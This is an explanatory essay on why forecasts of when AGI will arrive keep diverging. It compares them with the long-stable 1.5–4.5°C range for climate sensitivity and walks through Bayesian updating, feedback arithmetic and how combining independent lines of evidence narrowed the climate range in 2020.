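# Why disagreement over AGI timelines does not shrink, and what the long-stubborn range for climate sensitivity suggests

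## What a timeline and a climate sensitivity estimate are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, found that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved in a few years from mid-century towards much nearer dates. The shift appears in surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets and models that extrapolate trends in computing power, although individual forecasters have sometimes moved to later dates.

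Many people who follow the same events have not moved closer together in their forecasts. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and progress feeds on itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that such an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and gave full automation even odds by 2040. He had moved his estimate earlier, from a previous figure of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

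In 1979 a panel of scientists estimated climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The official range was still the same in 2013. It narrowed in 2020, when researchers combined several largely independent kinds of evidence. Whether AGI forecasters could narrow their range in a similar way depends in part on how alike the two kinds of estimate are.

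### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run rise in average surface temperature caused by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space, so the surface warms until the planet again loses as much heat as it takes in from the sun. In its simplest form the calculation is a division:

S = F / L

Here S is the sensitivity, F is the heat a doubling of CO2 holds back (in watts per square metre), and L is the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. If F is 4, a round number, the Earth warms by 2°C when L is 2 and by 4°C when L is 1. Scientists know F fairly well, so most of the doubt is about L.

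No one can run the experiment, so researchers have to choose which hypothetical version of it they mean. The 1979 panel meant the warming after the climate had settled, with ice sheets and vegetation held at their present state. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) used a more practical measure. It took the first 150 years of the response to a hypothetical sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, projected where the warming would end, and scaled the result to one doubling.

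Climate sensitivity matters for policy because it determines how much warming emissions cause. If sensitivity is 2°C rather than 4°C, a given concentration of carbon dioxide causes half as much long-run warming, so a government can allow far more emissions and still meet its temperature target. Sherwood and colleagues note that in climate models, their measure of sensitivity correlates very closely (0.95, where 1 is perfect) with warming over this century if emissions stay high. They also cite a 2015 estimate that halving the uncertainty would save ten trillion dollars on average. That estimate optimistically assumes that governments would respond to the better information in the best possible way.

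The range needs a probability. The 1979 panel gave none for its range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, judged the same range at least 66% likely to contain the true value. Sherwood and colleagues estimated a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it.

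### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation people reduce it to one year, usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. The 80% interval conveys more. It runs from the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have reached the milestone to the year by which they think there is a 90% chance.

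Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI very soon, so his distribution is a useful example. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduced it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The distribution shows when Kokotajlo expects AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The curve peaks in 2028, the single year Kokotajlo considered most likely, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. The probability declines slowly after the peak, which pulls the median to 2030. The 80% interval starts in 2027 and ends somewhere after 2050, so he gave a 10% chance that such AI was more than about 25 years off.

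Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Suppose the current term ends in January 2029, no such AI exists, and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. The 28% drops out, and the remaining 72% has to be rescaled to 100%. The next term's share becomes 35/72, or 49%, which puts the new median at about the start of 2033. Kokotajlo's median would then be about three years later than before, but this would not refute the original forecast, which gave a 72% probability to no such AI arriving in the current term.

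Kokotajlo has moved the other way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 post that he co-wrote, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI of this kind would arrive before 2028. The older curve is still a useful example of how to read one.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty is the width of one forecaster's distribution, while disagreement is the distance between forecasters. Three colleagues' forecasts for a single milestone show why the two should be kept separate, though people tend to confuse them. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), meaning AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it.

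| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

The three medians lie within 26 months of one another, while Lifland's interval is about twenty times that wide. The three differ most in how much probability they leave for the 2040s and beyond. Someone who heard only the medians would miss this difference and think that the three nearly agreed and were fairly confident.

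Comparing single dates can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, while Erdil's median for a slightly different milestone is 2040. But Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Each gives the other's view a serious chance of being right, and Patel reports that neither man thought the difference was huge.

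The climate range of 2.6 to 3.9°C mostly reflects uncertainty, since it is the width of one distribution published jointly by 25 authors. Most accounts of the AGI dispute describe disagreement. They report that one camp names 2027 and another 2045, but leave out the width of each person's distribution. The two ranges, as they usually appear, therefore measure different things. A pooled AGI forecast is a fairer counterpart to the climate figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) produced one by averaging the distributions of the AI researchers who answered its survey. The width of such an average reflects both uncertainty and disagreement, because its variance, the standard measure of spread, equals the average of the individual variances (uncertainty) plus the variance of the individual means (disagreement).

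Even a pooled forecast can mislead. Grace and colleagues drew a confidence band around their average that was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, and warned that it had narrowed because there were more respondents. The respondents' views had not converged. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion but does not affect how far apart the opinions are.

### The milestones that people call AGI

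A timeline means little without a stated milestone, and forecasters use "AGI" for several different ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly uses narrower milestones instead of the term, which it keeps as a loose label for all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI carefully and reports forecasts from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of specialists and of people with a record of accurate forecasting.

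| Milestone | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans | Grace and colleagues |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding | Lifland and colleagues |
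| AI that dominates top experts | AI matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of cognitive work | AI Futures Project |
| AGI, for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | A commercial system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |

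These milestones differ in kind as well as in difficulty. An Automated Coder could exist while AI remained poor at law or medicine. The panel's definition excludes physical work and sets a limit on cost. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including physical ones, and counts as reached once this is feasible, even if no one adopts the technology.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift the answer by more than the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's timelines. The pooled forecast of 2023 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116, even though the two look nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They suggest, among other things, that considering particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering the question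 about full automation may have made respondents more cautious.

Definitions have troubled climate scientists too, but much less. Sherwood and colleagues say that vague or differing definitions may have made some estimates look inconsistent when they were not. In a set of climate models, however, the full long-run warming was on average only 6% higher than their 150-year measure. Climate scientists can therefore convert one measure into the other with modest error, but no one has a way to convert between timelines for an Automated Coder and for the full automation of labour.

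Agreeing on definitions would not settle the dispute. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often predict very different dates.

The wording also matters more now that AI is closer to some of these thresholds. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. Lifland and colleagues report that in November the independent evaluator METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

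### Prior, likelihood and updating

Both fields use Bayes's rule to describe the effect of evidence. The rule combines a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns to the hypotheses before counting the evidence. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. To update, one multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

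In an example with invented numbers, Ana thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI before 2035, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance. Then a striking new result appears. Both agree that it had a 60% chance of appearing by now if AGI is coming before 2035, and a 20% chance if it is not.

- Ana multiplies 0.30 by 0.6 to get 0.18, and 0.70 by 0.2 to get 0.14. Her new probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%.
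- Ben multiplies 0.05 by 0.6 to get 0.03, and 0.95 by 0.2 to get 0.19. His new probability is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or 14%.

Both have reasoned correctly and moved towards an earlier date, yet the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to more than 40. So forecasts can generally shift towards earlier dates without converging, even when nobody is ignoring the evidence.

The gap closes if such evidence keeps coming. After five independent results of the same strength, Ana would be at 99% and Ben at 93%. Enough evidence makes the prior nearly irrelevant, as is normal in laboratory science. Sherwood and colleagues say that the evidence on climate sensitivity has not reached that point, and they test how much their answer depends on the prior. For AGI, Ben may also not accept Ana's likelihoods. If he thinks the result is about equally probable whether AGI is near or far, no number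 of similar results should bring him closer to her.

The November forecast shows a real update of this sort. In August, even the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. They read METR's findings as implying a factor of 1.7. That was strong evidence against the model, so they moved their dates earlier and began looking for what they had got wrong.

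### A physical quantity and an event

Climate sensitivity is a property of the Earth. It has a value now, and treaties and investment booms will not change it, though they can change how much carbon dioxide people emit and therefore how much the Earth warms. The climate counterpart of an AGI date would be the year in which warming passes 2°C, which depends on both the sensitivity and what governments and companies do before then.

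An AGI date depends partly on what people do. Money, chips, regulation and war can all move it, so forecasters attach conditions. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". The August forecasts for an Automated Coder assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though their authors call for one in the same post. If governments took that advice, AGI could come well after 2027 without the forecasts being wrong, because their condition would not have been met.

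The two also differ in how they can be checked. Ice ages and the warming since the nineteenth century both provide evidence about the same sensitivity, after some correction for differing conditions, so scientists can test an estimate from one against an estimate from the other. The first arrival of AGI, if it happens at all, will be a single event. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

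## Why the climate sensitivity range stayed wide for forty years

The official range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C in both 1979 and 2013, despite far faster computers and decades of new measurements. Wagner and Zeckhauser's *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* describes the range as having "stalled" for over thirty-five years. However, it narrowed and widened again between those dates, and the same numbers meant something different in 2013 than in 1979.

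### The range from 1979 to 2013

In July 1979 a panel of nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House science office had asked for an independent judgement on carbon dioxide and climate. The panel relied mainly on five climate model runs from two American groups, one led by Syukuro Manabe and the other by James Hansen. Only one of the runs had been published. The five runs gave about 2 to 3.9°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

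In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979) explained how they set their range. They thought that Hansen's models probably exaggerated the extra warming from water vapour, high clouds, snow and ice, and that Manabe's probably understated it. So they took 2°C from Manabe's runs as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's as an upper bound. They then subtracted only 0.5°C from the lower bound, because they had found no sign of a strong cooling effect that the models had missed, and added 1°C to the upper bound, because they were unsure about high clouds. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses". The usual story, which the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2006) tells in *Climate sensitivity*, leaves out this reasoning. In that version, Charney averaged one model's 2°C and another's 4°C to get 3°C, then widened the range by half a degree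 at each end.

The panel's summary put climate sensitivity near 3°C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". In older statistical usage, a probable error gives a range with an even chance of containing the true value, but the panel did not say whether it meant this.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) repeated the range in its reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. In 2007 it raised the lower end, judging sensitivity "likely" to be between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C, and very unlikely to be below 1.5°C. The IPCC presented this as the first formally assessed likely range. Climate Audit's *The "First" Assessed Likely Range for Climate Sensitivity* (2007), a post on a blog critical of the IPCC, questioned that description, since earlier assessments had contained similar figures.

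Six years later the IPCC reversed the change. Its 2013 *Summary for Policymakers* again gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with values below 1°C extremely unlikely and values above 6°C very unlikely. It no longer gave a best estimate, which a footnote attributed to "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies". Pearce (2013), writing on the day of publication, found the footnote more interesting than the new lower limit. According to Scientific American's *IPCC Revises Climate Sensitivity*, climate sceptics seized on the lower limit in a leaked draft as proof that earlier estimates had been too high.

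The 1979 range was a panel's judgement about a handful of model runs, while the 2013 range also drew on measurements of the real climate. The later range was wide partly because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values, so it included disagreement as well as uncertainty, in the sense used for forecasters above.

### The arithmetic of feedbacks

A feedback is an effect of a change that strengthens or weakens that change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Warming also melts snow and ice that would have reflected sunlight, and it changes clouds in ways that can add to the warming or reduce it.

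Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, argued that the wide range follows from the way feedbacks add up. Without any feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. Suppose that each degree of warming changes vapour, ice and clouds by enough to cause a further f degrees. The total warming T then has to satisfy

T = 1.2 + f × T

and solving for T gives

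T = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Here f is the feedback factor. If f is 0.65, the initial 1.2°C of warming causes a further 0.78°C, which causes another 0.51°C, and so on in shrinking steps that add up to 3.4°C. If f were 1, the steps would never shrink, and the warming would grow without limit.

This is the earlier formula, S = F / L, in another form. Without feedbacks, the planet sheds about 3.3 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so a forcing of 4 watts per square metre warms it by 4 / 3.3, or about 1.2°C. Feedbacks that amplify warming reduce this heat loss by the fraction f.

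Roe and Baker took values of f from two studies that compared climate models. In one, water vapour (together with changes in how temperature falls with height) contributed 0.31, clouds 0.22, and snow and ice 0.09. The values for vapour and ice varied fairly little between models, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.02, but the standard deviation for clouds was 0.12. If the three errors are independent, clouds account for almost nine-tenths of the variance in the total.

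As typical values for the total, Roe and Baker used a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. One standard deviation either way gives the following:

| Feedback factor | Calculation | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.2 / 0.48 | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | 1.2 / 0.35 | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | 1.2 / 0.22 | 5.5°C |

An error of 0.13 in one direction takes 0.9°C off the answer, and the same error in the other direction adds 2°C. Doubt about f that is perfectly symmetrical therefore produces a lopsided range for sensitivity, with a long tail of high values. (Kokotajlo's AGI forecast was lopsided too, with its tail towards late dates.)

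So far this is uncontroversial. *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), posted on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate the day the paper appeared, pointed out that researchers had published essentially the same result in the 1980s. But Roe and Baker also concluded that foreseeable improvements in the understanding of feedbacks would not narrow the range by much, and they predicted that the next IPCC range would look much like that of 2007.

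We can use the table to check the first of these claims. If the standard deviation is halved to 0.065, f runs from 0.585 to 0.715, and the warming runs from 1.2 / 0.415 to 1.2 / 0.285, or about 2.9 to 4.2°C. Halving the uncertainty about feedbacks therefore shrinks the sensitivity range by more than half, from 3°C wide to 1.3°C.

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) made this objection in general form in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* They showed that when the mean of f is 0.65, the spread in sensitivity is roughly 9.8 times the spread in f. That multiplier is large, as Roe and Baker had said, but cutting the spread of f by a given percentage still cuts the spread of sensitivity by about the same percentage.

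Hannart and colleagues traced the opposite conclusion to how Roe and Baker had measured uncertainty. For feedbacks they had used the standard deviation, but for sensitivity they had used the probability that it lies between 4.5 and 8°C. That probability stays between 18 and 20% as the standard deviation of f falls from 0.20 to 0.10. As knowledge improves, probability moves into the interval from above 8°C and out of it below 4.5°C, and over this range the two changes nearly cancel. The same would happen with any fixed interval to one side of a distribution's centre, in any subject. Once the standard deviation drops below 0.10, the probability falls steeply, and Hannart and colleagues thought that the models of the day already gave a standard deviation of about 0.09.

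Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, granted that the range narrows by any measure as estimates of the feedback factor, f, become more precise. But they replied that the chance of sensitivity exceeding 4.5°C persists, because greater precision about f also raises the most likely value. They also measured how lopsided the distribution is. With the standard figures, the gap between the median and the 95th percentile is four times the gap between the 5th percentile and the median. Researchers would have to cut the standard deviation of f to 0.07 to reduce that ratio to two.

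They thought Hannart and colleagues went too far in calling the original result a mathematical artefact with no connection to climate, because estimates based on thermometer readings instead of models have the same long tail. By their figures, scientists knew the warming since the nineteenth century to within about 15%, but the net heating behind it only to within about 60%, mainly because they did not know how much sunlight aerosols (fine particles, many of them from pollution) had reflected. The observations therefore did not rule out that very little heating had caused the warming, in which case the climate would be extremely sensitive.

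Much of this exchange is about which quantity matters, and the formula partly supports both sides. With a mean of 0.65, the chance of more than 4.5°C is about 26% when the standard deviation is 0.13, 20% when it is 0.10, and 10% when it is 0.065. As Roe and Armour said, a modest improvement in knowledge leaves most of the dangerous tail in place. But halving the standard deviation removes more than half of the tail, which makes it hard to call the tail persistent.

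Their arithmetic explains why a small error about feedbacks becomes a large one about sensitivity and why the upper end of the range was so hard to bring down, but not why the errors about feedbacks lasted so long. The main reason was clouds. In 1979 Manabe's and Hansen's models differed on whether high clouds in the tropics would increase or decrease. In 2007 the IPCC still called clouds the largest source of uncertainty, and in 2013 it said only that their net effect was "likely" to amplify warming.

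The arithmetic also does not explain the 2013 change in the IPCC range. Roe and Baker's prediction about that range was right for the upper end, which stayed at 4.5°C, but the lower end moved, even though the formula magnifies errors least there.

Estimates based only on the physics of heating and feedbacks still have a long tail of high values. In 2021, after much progress on clouds, the IPCC's estimate of this kind still gave a likely range of 2.5 to 5.1°C, with a 5% chance of more than 7.7°C. The narrowing of the overall range therefore had to come from other kinds of evidence. RealClimate had expected this in 2007, arguing that data from past climates could narrow the range at the high end. Roe and Armour also expected further progress to come from combining estimates, though they warned that it would be very hard to establish how independent the estimates were.

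### The range as an anchor for policy

The range may also have stayed wide because of how people used it. In a 1998 study of the consensus around climate sensitivity, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that the agreed range worked as an anchor. It gave scientists and policymakers a shared reference point, and its numbers stayed the same while their meaning changed.

Lahn's *Boundary Objects* summarises the history behind this argument. Climate sensitivity began as a convenient way for modellers to compare two models. They doubled the carbon dioxide in each and looked at how much each one warmed. When scientists had to explain their results to governments, they used the same number as shorthand for how much warming to expect from continued emissions. Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC and had sat on Charney's panel, presented the 1.5 to 4.5°C range as one of his key messages to the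 first UN climate conference, in Berlin in 1995. By then people outside the field understood climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the Earth. This created a demand for scientists to determine its value, so its use in policy changed the science.

Sociologists call something like the 1.5 to 4.5°C range a boundary object, because different groups can work with it together without agreeing on exactly what it means. A modeller could read it as the spread of results from imperfect models, and a diplomat as the margin of error on a fact, without either having to correct the other.

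A number with this role would plausibly be awkward to change. Anyone proposing 1.7 to 4.2°C in 1995 would have had to explain to governments what was wrong with the old figures, and the evidence for such a small revision would not have been strong. That could explain why three successive IPCC reports repeated the range, but scientists could just as easily have reviewed the evidence each time and found no good reason to change it, since clouds were still poorly understood.

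The later reports, which van der Sluijs and colleagues could not have known about, are a better test of the anchoring explanation. If the range had been mainly an anchor, the IPCC should have been reluctant to change it. Instead it raised the lower end in 2007 and lowered it again in 2013, which brought some bad publicity. It also stopped giving a best estimate in the 2013 report. Anchoring may well have helped to hold the range in place during the 1990s, but it does not explain well why the range was still wide in 2013.

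### How the pattern of ocean warming misled

The 2013 reversal came from new evidence that turned out to be misleading. It is the clearest example of how the methods of individual studies kept the range wide.

Differing definitions of climate sensitivity were part of the problem. According to the IPCC, assessments before its 2021 report took sensitivity either from models with a simplified ocean and doubled carbon dioxide, or from models with a full ocean and quadrupled carbon dioxide. The 2021 definition also lets vegetation respond, which Charney's did not. These differences are too small to explain a range 3°C wide. The IPCC estimates that the processes it added to the definition in 2021 roughly cancel out.

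A larger problem affected estimates based on the warming since the nineteenth century. The method is attractive because it depends much less on climate models. Researchers take the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other causes, subtract the heat still going into the ocean, and divide by the warming so far. That gives L, the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree, and F / L gives the sensitivity. With Roe and Armour's figures, the planet was shedding 0.90 watts per square metre after 0.76°C of warming, so L is about 1.2. With their value of 3.7 for F, the sensitivity is 3.1°C.

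The answer depends heavily on the 0.90, which was the least certain of the numbers. By 2013 researchers had longer temperature records and new estimates of the heating, and several studies of this kind had produced best estimates between 1.5 and 2°C. Most climate models gave higher values. The IPCC lowered the bottom of its range to include the low estimates and declined to name a best value.

L, the heat the planet sheds per degree of warming, depends on where the warming happens. The low estimates were all based on the assumption that L is constant, so that its value so far would also be its long-run value.

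In the western tropical Pacific, warm surface water feeds tall storm clouds, which carry heat high into the atmosphere. From there the heat spreads across the tropics and escapes easily to space. It also warms the air above the cooler eastern Pacific, which traps moisture near the surface and helps maintain sheets of low cloud that reflect sunlight. A degree of warming in the west therefore makes the planet lose a lot of heat. In the eastern Pacific, where air sinks, warming stays near the surface and tends to break up the low clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight.

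Over the historical period, the sea surface warmed much more in regions of rising air, such as the western Pacific, than in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. As a result, L, the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming, has been unusually large. The IPCC expects the eastern Pacific and the high latitudes to catch up eventually, although it has low confidence that they will do so this century. When they do, L will fall, so an estimate of long-run climate sensitivity that uses the historical L is too low.

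The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the size of the correction. Suppose that F is 4 and the historical record gives an L of 2, for a sensitivity of 2°C. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that L will eventually fall by about 0.5, give or take 0.5. The sensitivity stays at 2°C if L does not fall, rises to 2.7°C if L falls by 0.5, and rises to 4°C if L falls by 1. So the correction removes the strongest reason for believing that sensitivity is below 2°C, but it also makes the estimate from the historical record much less precise than it had seemed.

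Part of the pattern may be chance. The IPCC describes an experiment in which researchers ran one climate model through the historical period a hundred times. The runs differed only in the model's natural fluctuations, yet the inferred value of L varied by 0.5. The real Earth has had only one such history, and extending the thermometer record, which starts in the nineteenth century, can only partly show whether that history was typical.

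There is good evidence that the effect is real. Satellites show that the heat leaving the planet rises and falls with the pattern of sea temperatures, and models given the observed pattern respond similarly. The size of the effect is less certain. Estimates of it come from models, most of which do not produce the observed pattern on their own, and depend on which record of past sea temperatures researchers use. The problem was still unresolved in August 2026, when *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) addressed the limits of simulations that use observed sea temperatures.

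The studies behind the 2013 change therefore understated their uncertainty, because they accounted for measurement error but not for the possibility that L changes. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, thinks the field had understated its uncertainty from the beginning. In a Carbon Brief interview reposted by Skeptical Science, he said the Charney panel's estimate of its uncertainty was "way, way too small". By his account, scientists learned a great deal after 1979, but they also learned how much the panel had overlooked, so the published range stayed about as wide.

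Dessler's argument about the panel's method is persuasive, because two families of models that both left out the heat that ocean currents carry were a weak basis for a margin of 1.5°C. The range itself is harder to call too narrow, since later and better estimates have fallen inside it. The panel may have been lucky, but we can't tell from a single case.

The IPCC's treatment of the evidence also kept the range wide. In 2013 it considered models, the historical record and past climates but did not explicitly combine them into one estimate. A range that has to cover a low value from one method and a high value from another will be wide even if each method is fairly precise. A new study can widen such a range but can hardly narrow it. To do better, someone had to state the errors of each method in full and combine the likelihoods, as Sherwood and colleagues did in 2020.

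## How combining three lines of evidence narrowed the climate range

Combining the evidence on climate sensitivity was hard partly because, as Sherwood and colleagues note, the subject spans so many disciplines that a scientist usually fully understands only one or a few parts of it. The IPCC was badly placed to join the parts together. Sherwood and Forest (2024) point out in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* that the IPCC reviews published work in its reports and is not allowed to do new research for them.

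So 25 scientists did it themselves, in a project that followed a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. They first chose a single definition of sensitivity, the 150-year measure described earlier, so that all the evidence would apply to the same quantity.

### Three separate estimates

For the process evidence, the team used satellite observations, physical theory, global models and fine-scale cloud simulations to work out how each part of the climate responds to warming. Without feedbacks, the planet would shed 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Water vapour and the related temperature changes at height reduce that by 1.15, melting snow and ice by 0.30, and clouds by 0.45. That leaves L at 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With F at 4.0, the sensitivity is 4.0 / 1.30, or 3.1°C. This evidence alone gives a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6°C.

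Clouds were still the largest source of uncertainty, so the team divided them into six kinds and assessed each one separately. As the climate warms, high clouds rise and low clouds over the tropical oceans thin out, both of which add to the warming. Storm clouds in the tropics seem to reduce warming, but by less than the other two changes increase it. For sensitivity to be below 2°C, clouds overall would have to reduce warming, which the team judged very unlikely.

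The historical evidence was the warming since the nineteenth century. The team subtracted 0.5 from L, give or take 0.3, to correct for the misleading pattern of ocean warming. Even with this correction, the record was strong evidence against low sensitivity, because a very insensitive climate could hardly have warmed by nearly 1°C. It was much weaker evidence against high sensitivity, because of the long-standing uncertainty about aerosols.

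The evidence from the distant past came mainly from two periods. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the Earth was 3 to 7°C colder than in the last few thousand years before industry. Ice cores preserve a direct record of the greenhouse gases of the time. The ice sheets also cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight. The team counted them as an outside cause instead of a feedback because its definition of sensitivity leaves out such slow changes. The most likely sensitivity based on this period is about 2.5°C. The mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, was 1 to 5°C warmer than preindustrial times, and the most likely sensitivity based on it is about 3.2°C.

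### Multiplying the likelihoods

The team combined the lines of evidence by multiplying the likelihoods that each one gave to each possible sensitivity. On a scale where the best-fitting value scores 1, a sensitivity of 1°C scores about 0.1 on the evidence from cold periods and about 0.2 on the evidence from warm ones, for a product of about 0.02. Either record alone makes 1°C unlikely, and the two together nearly exclude it.

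Estimates do not have to match to be combined, as long as they overlap. Sherwood and colleagues give an example in which one line of evidence puts sensitivity above 3°C and another puts it between 0 and 4°C. The ranges look very different, but together they place sensitivity between 3 and 4°C. Some of the disagreement that kept the IPCC from offering a best estimate in 2013 would have been useful information in this kind of calculation.

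### What independence is worth

Multiplying likelihoods in this way is valid only if the lines of evidence have independent errors. Suppose a thermometer with a standard deviation of 2°C measures the temperature of a bowl of water, and an equally accurate instrument that works on a different principle gives the same reading. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4°C. Reading the first thermometer twice would leave the standard deviation at 2°C, because the same fault would affect both readings.

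Most real cases lie between these two. Take n equally good estimates, each with standard deviation σ, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

For three estimates, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation, compared with one estimate | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
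|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Adding more estimates of the same kind does not narrow the range much. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them never reduces the standard deviation below about 71% of a single estimate's, however many there are.

The team left out one group of studies partly for this reason. These studies found a feature of today's climate that goes with high or low sensitivity across a set of climate models, then used its observed value to estimate the real sensitivity. Seventeen such estimates lay between 2.8 and 4.2°C and averaged 3.6°C, with a standard deviation of 0.42°C. If they had been independent, the error in their average would have been only about 0.1°C. But they relied on the same collections of models, and four of five earlier relationships of this type had failed to predict sensitivity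 in a newer generation of models. When the team added this evidence as a test, with a wide margin of error, the final range moved up by 0.1°C.

### The search for shared errors

Sherwood and colleagues went through the errors they could think of in the three main lines of evidence and asked how each would affect the different estimates. Some of these errors would partly cancel out. For instance, if scientists have misjudged how strongly aerosols cool the climate, the historical estimate will be wrong in one direction and the ice-age estimate probably in the other, because the air was much dustier during the ice age.

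Climate models were an obvious possible source of shared error, since the team used them somewhere in every line of evidence. Modellers know how much the Earth has warmed and may have discarded models that did not fit, so an error in the historical record could also have affected the process evidence. To guard against this, the team did not use the sensitivity values produced by the models, and it checked the feedbacks against satellite data and cloud simulations.

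They found one important error that could push the process and historical estimates in the same direction. The correction for the pattern of ocean warming assumes that the eastern Pacific will eventually catch up. If carbon dioxide itself favours warming in the west, the models lack a process that limits warming, and both estimates are too high. To test this, the team assumed that the two lines of evidence shared half the variance in the pattern correction. With their figures, that implies a correlation of only about 0.18 between the two estimates. The 90% range from these two lines widened from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

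The shared error has a small effect because each line of evidence also has large errors of its own. It would matter more if scientists reduced those errors, for example by measuring aerosols better, but not the shared one.

### The combined range and its tests

With all the evidence included, the 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C and the median was 3.1°C. The team could not search for shared errors that nobody had thought of, so it repeated the calculation without whole lines of evidence. Removing a line also removes any hidden dependence between it and the others, so the new results show roughly how much such a dependence could distort the estimate.

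| Evidence used | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without historical warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without past warm periods | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without past cold periods | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
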